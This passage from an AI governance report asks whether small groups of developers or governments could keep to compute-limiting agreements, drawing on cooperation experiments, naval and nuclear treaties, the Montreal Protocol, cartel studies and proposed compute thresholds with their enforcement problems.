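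When players had to choose between full cooperation and none, pairs cooperated 57% of the time and groups of nine 13%. Full cooperation was rare in groups of four or more. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more with experience. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Larger groups did not cooperate more over time.

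Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what others will do. Suppose each player either cooperates until someone defects or never cooperates at all. In the basic version, cooperating costs a player 4 points in the opening moment, whatever the others do. If all the others cooperate too, it brings 4 extra points in every later moment. Let p be the probability that any one rival cooperates and N the number of players. Cooperating then pays if

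p^(N − 1) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,

where δ is the chance that the game continues from one tenth of a second to the next. That chance was about 0.9983, so δ/(1 − δ) is 599. A player in a pair should cooperate if there is even a 0.2% chance that the other will. The required chance for each rival is 12% in a group of four, 20% in a group of five and 45% in a group of nine. All these groups could keep cooperating if they started, but a member of a larger group needs more confidence in every other member to take the risk.

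A flexible limit may not solve this. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann let a separate set of participants choose any level of cooperation from none to full, cooperation fell sharply. Small reductions in effort seem to have led others to reduce theirs. If so, that is a reason to write clear limits into a compute agreement.

### Public goods and larger groups

In a public-goods experiment, each player decides how much to keep and how much to give to a fund that benefits everyone. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups contributed less when each member's return from the fund fell as the group grew. When the return was held constant, groups of ten contributed no less than groups of four.

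Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the test to groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom played for extra credit in an economics course. Each student divided 50 tokens in each of ten rounds between a private account, which paid the student one cent per token, and a group account, which usually paid every member either 0.30 or 0.75 cents per token. Groups of 40 and 100 gave more on average than groups of four and ten when the group account paid 0.30 cents, but group size made no clear difference at 0.75 cents. Three experiments that paid cash to groups of 40 also produced high contributions, so the course credit probably doesn't explain the large groups' giving.

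These results are compatible with the market experiments, because the gains from cooperation grew with group size. When a token in the group account paid each member 0.30 cents, it was worth 1.2 cents in total to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of 100. Full cooperation would have earned each member 10 cents more per round in the small group and $14.50 more in the large one, before the conversion into course credit. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept the gain per member constant, cooperation fell as groups grew.

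Later public-goods studies, which Martínez-Martínez and Normann review, have mixed results. Diederich and colleagues found that contributions rose with group size across groups of 10, 40 and 100. Nosenzo and colleagues found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return was low, but less when it was high.

These results apply better to safety research than to restraint. A single developer that refused to slow down might undo the effect of the others' restraint, whereas one selfish student in the experiments could not cancel what the others had given.

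### A catastrophe at an unknown point

The fear of a shared disaster may not discourage cheating if nobody knows where the danger begins. Scott Barrett, whose treaty models appear above, and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Cooperation collapsed when players did not know what would trigger the catastrophe, but uncertainty about how bad it would be made little difference.

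Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty a group could tolerate. They put 500 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than required, every member lost €15. The requirement was either 150 chips or a number that a computer picked at random from a range around 150 after everyone had decided. Students first announced how much they would contribute, but these announcements were not binding.

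After the cheap chips, another chip costs its buyer €0.95 net of the €0.05 it pays back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. When everyone else does their share, buying the last chips therefore pays only if

15 / R ≥ 0.95, which means R ≤ 15.8.

The results changed abruptly between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as this predicts.

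| Chips required | Groups that made themselves safe | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None, though one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Even with the widest range, each student would have ended up €14 better off if everyone had bought every chip than if nobody had bought any. The groups failed because each student could save money by leaving the last few chips to the others.

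All the groups had ten members, so the experiment does not show whether groups of three would have done better. But the condition for R depends only on what each player stands to lose and what each gives up by holding back, not on the number of players. A smaller group of AI developers would face the same problem if they were as unsure as these students about where the danger lay. An agreed compute threshold would give them a definite rule, but a developer who thought the real danger lay far above it would still be tempted to cheat. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which an uncertain danger still led to more cooperation than no danger.

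### Role-play about AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game about the development of advanced AI. Teams play governments and AI firms, choosing what to research and how to treat their rivals, and facilitators decide what happens next. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Racing tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements and ran into doubts about whether they would hold.

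The game includes much that the economic experiments leave out, such as hacking, sudden crises and tension between a firm and its own government. It is weaker evidence about group size, because the organisers did not set out to compare otherwise identical games with different numbers of rivals. The facilitators' judgment also affects how dangerous AI turns out to be and whether anyone catches a cheat, and the case for an agreement depends on both. The players lose nothing if their firm fails, and people who volunteer to spend a day playing a game about AI risk may worry about it more than most executives do. Role-play is more useful for discovering moves that planners have overlooked than for estimating how often an agreement would succeed.

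### From students to AI developers

Students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment earned about £14 each. Billions of dollars would surely make people think harder, but larger stakes do not by themselves make cooperation more or less likely. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, multiplying every payment by a million would leave the critical range at 15.8 chips. The incentive to cooperate depends on the ratio of the loss from a disaster to the cost of holding back, and AI developers disagree about both.

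The effect of group size might also depend on participants' experience. Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite an experiment by Waichman and colleagues in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers who took part. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about applying results from students to executives.

Unequal strength seems to be less of an obstacle to applying the market results, because Horstmann and colleagues found the same decline from two firms to four when the firms were unequal. A bigger obstacle is that no participant in any of these experiments could win permanently by cheating.

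The experiments also make cheating easy to see. Fonseca and Normann showed participants every price after each round, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann continuously displayed the share of the group that was cooperating. A developer can hide a training run for months, so small groups would probably cooperate less well over compute than they did in the laboratory.

The finding about talk probably carries over best to AI developers, since it does not depend on the size of the payments and leading developers already make public statements about slowing down. But governments can discourage companies from talking. In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, the risk of sanctions made participants less likely to talk openly about fixing prices, and prices were lower when they talked less openly. Competition law is meant to have this effect, but fear of sanctions could also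 keep AI developers from working out the details of a safety agreement. The antitrust exemption that the firms want, or talks hosted by a government, might remove that fear.

If governments negotiated on behalf of their firms, the United States and China would form a group of two, the size that cooperated most in nearly all the market experiments. But pairs in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's study cooperated only a little more than half the time, and players got better at cooperating by playing several games with different partners.

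## Past agreements among small groups: warships, nuclear exports, chemicals and cartels

Governments and firms have often agreed to limit something valuable that only a few of them held. Unlike players in a laboratory game, they had large sums of money or naval fleets at stake and years in which to cheat. The number of parties is a poor guide to how long these agreements lasted. How much a party could gain by breaking the agreement before the others responded is a better guide.

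### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships at a cost that worried their governments. At a conference in Washington in February 1922, the three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to a treaty that cancelled most of the battleships and battlecruisers then under construction and set ceilings for the future (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

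| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The five navies' battleship ceilings give an effective number of 4.1, close to the 4.5 for the leading AI developers at the end of 2025. Only the United States, Britain and Japan had a decisive say, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

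Japan had asked for a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, and Japan made a similar promise. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet too. Moderates in Japan also feared the cost of a naval race.

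The treaty had no inspectors. Each country had to tell the others the size of any new battleship, and naval attachés did much of the checking. CIMSEC, a naval affairs organisation, describes the few American attachés who remained after the war interviewing officials and collecting newspaper clippings. These methods were enough to count battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not to determine their weight. The treaty measured a ship's weight fully equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water, and the history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship ever sailed in that condition. The blog reports extensive cheating on tonnage and calls Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case.

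A bigger problem was that the treaty limited the size of each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the navies raced to build them. The United States, Britain and Japan tried to end this race in Geneva in 1927 and failed. They succeeded in London in 1930, after new American and British leaders had taken a personal interest in a deal. All five powers also agreed not to start building replacement battleships before 1937, with a few exceptions, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

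Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later, after thirteen years in force. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria, and its navy would no longer accept a smaller fleet than the American one. Leaving brought Japan no quick advantage. It began the battleship Yamato, which far exceeded the old limit of 35,000 tons, in November 1937, and the ship entered service only in December 1941. Japan's rivals therefore had seven years from the notice to respond. They had also signed a treaty in London in 1936 that let members exceed the limits if an outsider did so first (Naval Gazing, 2019).

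### American and Soviet missiles

The missile agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the clearest case of an agreement between two near-equals. Serious talks began only in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They chose launchers because satellites could count missile silos. But the freeze did not cover warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile, and their stocks of warheads grew quickly.

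A 1987 treaty went much further. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991), published by the U.S. Naval Institute, argued that growing Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspection, together with modern intelligence, would keep the risk of violations very low.

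The treaty later failed anyway. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

Over half a century, the same two parties went from a loose freeze to the destruction of a whole class of weapons, and then to no limits at all. Because the number of parties did not change, it cannot explain any of these shifts. Political relations, the available means of inspection and the rise of a third power probably explain most of them.

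### Nuclear exports

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Exporters were competing to sell reactors, and American officials feared the competition would help more countries get nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, authorised secret talks among the suppliers. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* lists the resulting group's seven founders as Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

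The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* lists the basic conditions an earlier committee had set for nuclear exports. The buyer had to promise not to make explosives, accept international inspections and demand the same of anyone it resold the goods to. The new group also included France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Membership is voluntary, and each government enforces the rules through its own export licenses.

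According to Nonpro Archive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), a summary of a British diplomatic file, the group had seven members in 1975, later became inactive, then revived in 1991 and had 29 members by June 1993. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the current number as 48.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its toughest rules in 1992, when it already had more than twenty members. Inspectors had recently discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons program. The members agreed to supply only countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, and to control goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. The discovery in Iraq therefore did more to tighten the rules than the group's smaller size had done earlier. But the group decides by consensus, so each new member adds a possible veto. In 2008 it exempted India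 from the inspection rule under American pressure, and China has since blocked India from joining.

The founders of the nuclear export group only had to give up some sales, and kept all their own reactors and weapons. The closest parallel in AI is an agreement among chip-making countries to restrict whom they supply. The group's record offers much less evidence about whether the leading AI developers would limit themselves.

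### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled sprays until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In the 1980s about twenty companies made most of the world's supply, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, and later moved up the date for a complete phase-out in rich countries to 1996. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help them pay for new equipment. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and has ended nearly all production of CFCs.

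Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical their countries make, import and export, and scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. The protocol also bans trade in CFCs with countries that don't join, the kind of restriction Barrett recommends for enforcing participation.

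The small number of producers probably helped, because governments had few firms to regulate and a few laboratories could develop substitutes for CFCs. But the substitutes mattered more. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. They would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would switch while CFCs remained on sale. A rule that bound every producer therefore suited DuPont, and it had little reason to cheat. AI developers have no comparable substitute for compute.

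### What hundreds of cartels add

Four treaties are too few for statistical analysis, but economists have studied hundreds of cartels, groups of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed this work and found that average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades.

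The evidence on how long cartels last gives little sign that larger ones are harder to sustain, although the price game described earlier implies that they should be. In one American sample, 52% of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. That difference could easily be chance, because the sample has so few large cartels. In the nineteenth century, a cartel of three or four railroads in the American Midwest formed three times and lasted 1.7 years on average. A cartel of fifteen railroads in the South lasted five years on average, possibly because its members' lines competed less directly.

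An industry association or a government played a key role in every recent international cartel with more than about half a dozen firms. The sample of cartels that lasted longest, ten years on average, consisted of Japanese export cartels with active state support.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, then tested several explanations at once on 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had 2 to 35 members, with an average of 7.4, and lasted 8.1 years on average. The number of members had no significant effect on the risk of breaking up. Levenstein and Suslow write that every comparable study has found the same, but their earlier survey includes one in which cartels with more members lasted significantly longer.

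#### How cartels end

Cheating ends cartels less often than theory would suggest. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review includes case studies of 19 industries, with 50 periods of collusion. Cheating ended less than 10% of these periods, while new competitors ended just over a third, failed bargaining about a quarter, war 15% and legal action just over 10%. In some larger surveys, cheating and disagreement together account for between 24% and 59% of cartel breakdowns, but these surveys do not separate secret cheating from open quarrels over market shares.

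Outside producers can quickly undermine a cartel. A few firms controlled most of the market for vitamin B6 until Chinese producers outside the cartel raised their share of world sales from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. Three of the studies in the 2006 review found that cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market. For AI, this suggests that the number of signatories to an agreement matters less than who stays outside it.

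Many cartels tolerated a little cheating. A third of those in the 2010 study had rules for members to compensate one another. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy vitamins from firms that had sold less than theirs. Cartels with such rules were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. A compute agreement could similarly require a developer that exceeded its quota to give the others part of its next quota, though this would be useless if the extra compute had already given it a decisive lead.

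Cartels that punished cheats were more likely to collapse, though punishment may not have caused the collapse, since cartels in trouble have more occasion to punish. Cartels were also more likely to break up when a member's income no longer covered its interest payments. This is worrying for AI because developers with large compute bills may be just as impatient for revenue.

#### Why discovered cartels may mislead

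Most of these studies rely on cartels that prosecutors caught, which may differ from the ones they missed. Short-lived cartels may end before anyone notices them, which would make the average duration look too long. Or the best-hidden cartels may last longest, which would make it look too short.

Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, worked out when this matters. Suppose a cartel has a probability k of collapsing in any year, and the authorities have a probability q of discovering it if it survives. It gets through the year with probability (1 − k)(1 − q), so its expected life in years is

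1 / (k + q − kq).

If every cartel had the same chances of collapse and discovery, the average duration of discovered cartels would match that of all cartels. Cartels differ, so there is some bias, but Harrington and Wei find that it is modest. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being discovered, which implies an average life of about six years.

That correction applies to duration, and a different bias affects the number of members. Groups that find agreement hard may never form a cartel, so the large cartels in these samples may be unusually well organised. Connor (2011) found that the great majority of discovered cartels had fewer than ten members. This could be because small groups reach agreement more easily, or because many industries have only a few firms. Pairs of firms that collude silently, as some did in the laboratory, would not appear in the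 data. The evidence therefore suggests that size makes little difference once a cartel exists, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a group will form one.

Studies of legal cartels avoid the bias from prosecution. In a sample of 151 industries in Britain, where cartels had to register, collusion was more common in more concentrated industries, but only up to a point. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) covers 193 Finnish manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990, when most cartels were legal. At least 134 had a nationwide cartel at some time, and the paper's model implies that nearly all had one by the end of the 1980s. If so, an industry did not need an exceptionally small number of firms to reach an agreement. Finland is small, however, so many of its industries may have had few firms. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, by the same researchers, reports that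 cartels that only divided up markets often had just two members.

### Which feature best explains success

In the table, "gain from cheating" means what a party could win before the others found out and responded.

| Agreement | Parties | Equality of strength | Ease of checking | Gain from cheating | Government able to enforce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | 5 | Two equals, one at 60%, two at 33% | Easy for ships, hard for tonnage | Small, as ships took years to build | None above the parties | Thirteen years, mostly kept |
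| US–Soviet missile limits | 2 | Nearly equal | Easy for launchers, hard for warheads | Small, as both kept thousands of warheads | None above the parties | Several treaties from 1972, the last of which expired in 2026 |
| Nuclear suppliers' group | 7, now 48 | Very unequal | Moderate | Some export sales | Each over its own exporters | Still operating, with exceptions |
| Montreal Protocol | 25, now 198 | Very unequal | Easy | Small, as substitutes were near | Each over its own firms | Nearly all CFC production ended |
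| Private cartels | Usually under 10 | Varied | Often hard | Some extra sales | Usually none, and often a hostile one | Five to eight years on average |

The two agreements with the most members have lasted best, but this doesn't show that large groups cooperate better, because countries join readily when an agreement requires little of them, and small groups often form around the hardest rivalries. Changes within a single agreement are better evidence because the number of parties can stay the same. The same three naval powers failed to reach an agreement in 1927 and reached one in 1930. Japan kept to the battleship limits while it expected to gain from them, then withdrew once it thought it could do better alone.

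Rivals of similar strength have reached agreements. American and Soviet leaders agreed to their first arms limits as their forces became more equal, and the surveys of cartels found that small groups of similar-sized firms were more successful at raising prices. This weakens the claim that evenly matched rivals are bound to race, although firms that share a market are not competing for a single prize.

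Ease of checking influenced what the parties chose to limit, and they cheated or expanded where limits were hard to check or absent. Japan left openly, so ease of checking did not determine whether parties stayed. Governments' power over their own firms clearly helped in the chemical and nuclear cases, but there was no higher authority over the governments themselves in any of the four treaties.

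Judging from these few cases, success was most closely related to how little the parties could gain by cheating. That gain was smallest for CFCs, because the leading producers expected to profit from replacing them. The naval limits failed when Japan came to value a larger fleet more than the savings from restraint. None of the agreements in the table limited something that could have given a cheater a permanent victory. The closest example is the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The United States and the Soviet Union were the only decisive parties, but they never agreed. The United States then had the only atomic bombs and wanted controls in place before it gave them up, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first.

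### How AI differs from these cases

Battleships have no civilian use, so counting them was a good way to measure a country's naval power. Counting AI chips is much less informative, because the same chips also serve ordinary customers. Nuclear technology is a closer parallel, because the same plants can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. The nuclear exporters dealt with this by letting trade continue under inspection, which requires inspectors to measure the material. Inspectors have no equally reliable way to measure how a chip has been used.

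Efficiency also changes much faster in AI. Tonnage remained a usable measure of battleships throughout the Washington treaty, and a ton of a given CFC does the same damage every year. But a fixed compute threshold allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. The missile freeze had a similar weakness, because new technology put more warheads on each launcher. The parties to a compute agreement would have to keep revising the threshold, and each revision would reopen the bargaining, which was one of the most common reasons cartels broke up.

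Finally, the ships and missiles belonged to governments, while companies own most frontier-scale clusters. Private suppliers could still obstruct arms control. In 1929 it emerged that American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, who worked against an agreement at the Geneva naval conference. But governments could cancel the shipbuilders' orders. A government that agreed to limit AI compute would have to restrict machines that companies had already bought and still owed money on. DuPont accepted similar restrictions when it had a replacement to sell.

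## How the number of parties grows as the compute limit falls

A compute agreement has to cover everyone who could exceed its limit, so a lower limit means more parties. About eight organizations have enough chips to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. Perhaps 500 to 2,000 have enough to train one with 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth as much, in the same time. An agreement among only a few actors would therefore need a high limit, and a high limit becomes less protective every year as algorithms improve.

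### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which specify a limit on training compute. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, propose the highest limits. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a lower one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the lowest.

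| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above | Ban on clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None, but they monitor any set of more than 16 H100-equivalents |

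The limits on computing speed may matter more than the limits on total compute. About 10,000 H100s have a peak speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a cluster of that size would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Amazon's cluster at New Carlisle is about 80 times as fast as Miotti's speed limit and eight times as fast as Aguirre's.

Some earlier drafts set much lower thresholds. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty that Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 had a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in about a month. Other proposals from 2023 and 2024 had thresholds as high as 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures differ so much partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low limit because of this uncertainty.

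### How long each limit takes to reach

In training, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of C FLOP on N chips therefore takes

t = C / (N × 4 × 10¹⁴)

seconds. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many organizations owned or rented at least that many chips, mostly as of the end of 2025.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁷ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²² | Organizations |
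|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 25 seconds | About 8 |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 3 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes | 20–40 |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 29 days | 3 days | 42 minutes | 100–300 |
| 1,000 | 79 years | 9.5 months | 29 days | 7 hours | 500–2,000 |
| 16 | 5,000 years | 50 years | 5 years | 18 days | Tens of thousands |

The eight at the top are probably the five hyperscalers, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which passed a million during 2026. For smaller fleets, the ownership data give only a ceiling on the number of owners. About 4.5 million H100-equivalents belonged to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, so at most 450 of these other owners could have had 10,000 or more each, and at most 4,500 could have had 1,000 or more. Fleets vary widely in size, so the true numbers are probably well below those ceilings. But the world's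 stock has grown since then, and the ceilings leave out customers who rent chips from the hyperscalers.

A party needs fewer chips if it spreads a training run over more time. One H100 performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a year-long run takes about 79,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, 790 to reach 10²⁵ and 79 to reach 10²⁴. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At that price, the chips for the three runs would cost about $2.5 billion, $25 million and $2.5 million. A university could afford the chips for the 10²⁴ run, but only a large company or a government could afford those for the 10²⁷ run.

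Far fewer developers have trained such models than could afford to. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Alibaba have each trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have trained models with 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The largest run in Epoch AI's data, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, though Epoch AI marks that figure as speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the compute behind the largest runs grows about fivefold each year. If so, the largest run would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP, double Grok 4's compute, within about five months. OpenAI's GPT-5 used much less, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth at the same rate from there would reach 10²⁷ only in spring 2027. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore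 apply to models that the leading developers have just trained or are about to train.

The number of countries also grows as the limit falls. The United States and China host about 82% of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of the organizations that could reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If the limit were low enough to reach with 79 chips, an agreement would have to cover many more countries, because almost any government could buy that many.

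### A treaty that two countries would run

In their draft, Scher and colleagues try to combine a very low limit with a very small group of decision-makers. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which the drafters think could take decades.

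As the first members of the executive council, the United States and China would both have to consent to any new policy, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The limits on training work as follows:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the 3 × 10²⁴ that went into DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can already download.
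- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing.
- Smaller runs need no permission. The technical body can also exempt uses that it judges safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

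A second set of rules covers the chips. Within 120 days, every government would have to find all sets of more than 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are, and private owners would keep their chips. Owners of small sets might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was being used for, its operator would have to switch it off.

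The drafters chose 16 H100s because few individuals own that many, and because that many would take impractically long to reach the banned amount of compute. They estimate two years, rather than the five in the table above, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic. They expect the rule to be hard to enforce, since sets of fewer than 100 chips are difficult to find.

The agreement would also ban research that makes training or chips much more efficient, because a limit on compute alone would let AI keep improving through better methods. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research. Inspectors would interview some of them and track where they work. Members could use sanctions against governments that break the rules or refuse to join and, as a last resort, act to disrupt the development of superintelligence.

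Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and they propose access to chips as a reward. They acknowledge that the plan would give up the American lead in AI and could expose secrets to inspectors, and that no government currently has the political will to adopt it.

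The draft shows that the small-numbers argument can still hold for bargaining when the limit is low. Two governments would negotiate, and the rest would accept the result or lose access to chips. But there would no longer be few sites to watch, as the argument also assumes. The council's small size also creates a problem, because a limit that has to change often would need the consent of two rivals each time.

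### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Enforcing a compute limit involves three tasks, according to Koopmanschap and Barten:

1. Inspectors have to make sure that the sites they know about keep the rules.
2. They have to track new chips so that these go only to known sites.
3. They have to find existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the third task fails first as the limit falls. The other two get more expensive, but they have no obvious breaking point. Inspectors at a known site can have the power cut if all else fails. New chips come from so few suppliers that inspectors could follow each one, or governments could halt production. (Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether these measures are technically possible, leaving aside law, cost and sovereignty.)

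Satellites can reliably spot a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centers that large usually have distinctive cooling equipment, but smaller ones look more and more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more candidates to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers of all kinds at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

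The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognize data centers in satellite images. When tested on a small sample, the software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all those below. Intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Sales records reveal more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to a particular company. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI together own about that many, so the share is high mostly because those seven companies hold so much. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had located data centers housing only 15% of the chips, though Epoch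 AI estimated its own coverage in December at 46%.

A site just small enough to escape detection by satellite could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Satellite monitoring could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP against sites of that size, but not a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁴. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest of which would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months. Enforcing even the highest limit would then depend on informants and intelligence agencies as well as satellites.

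Proposals have paid less attention to finding hidden chips than to inspecting known sites. Seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared call for on-site inspectors, but Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's include no way to find hidden chips. This gap is serious for Al Ramiah's proposal, because 10,000 chips would reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

A lower limit would require cooperation from more parties, eventually hundreds of organizations, and would make it easier for any one of them to cheat unnoticed because detection would be slower. In the price-fixing game described earlier, slower detection sharply cut the number of firms that could keep a deal.

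Tracking new chips would help with this, because the stock of undeclared chips would stop growing. If the world's total kept tripling each year, as it roughly did in 2025, chips from before the agreement would make up only a ninth of it after two years. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are right as long as old chips keep working and better algorithms let them do more.

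### How efficiency gains lower the limit

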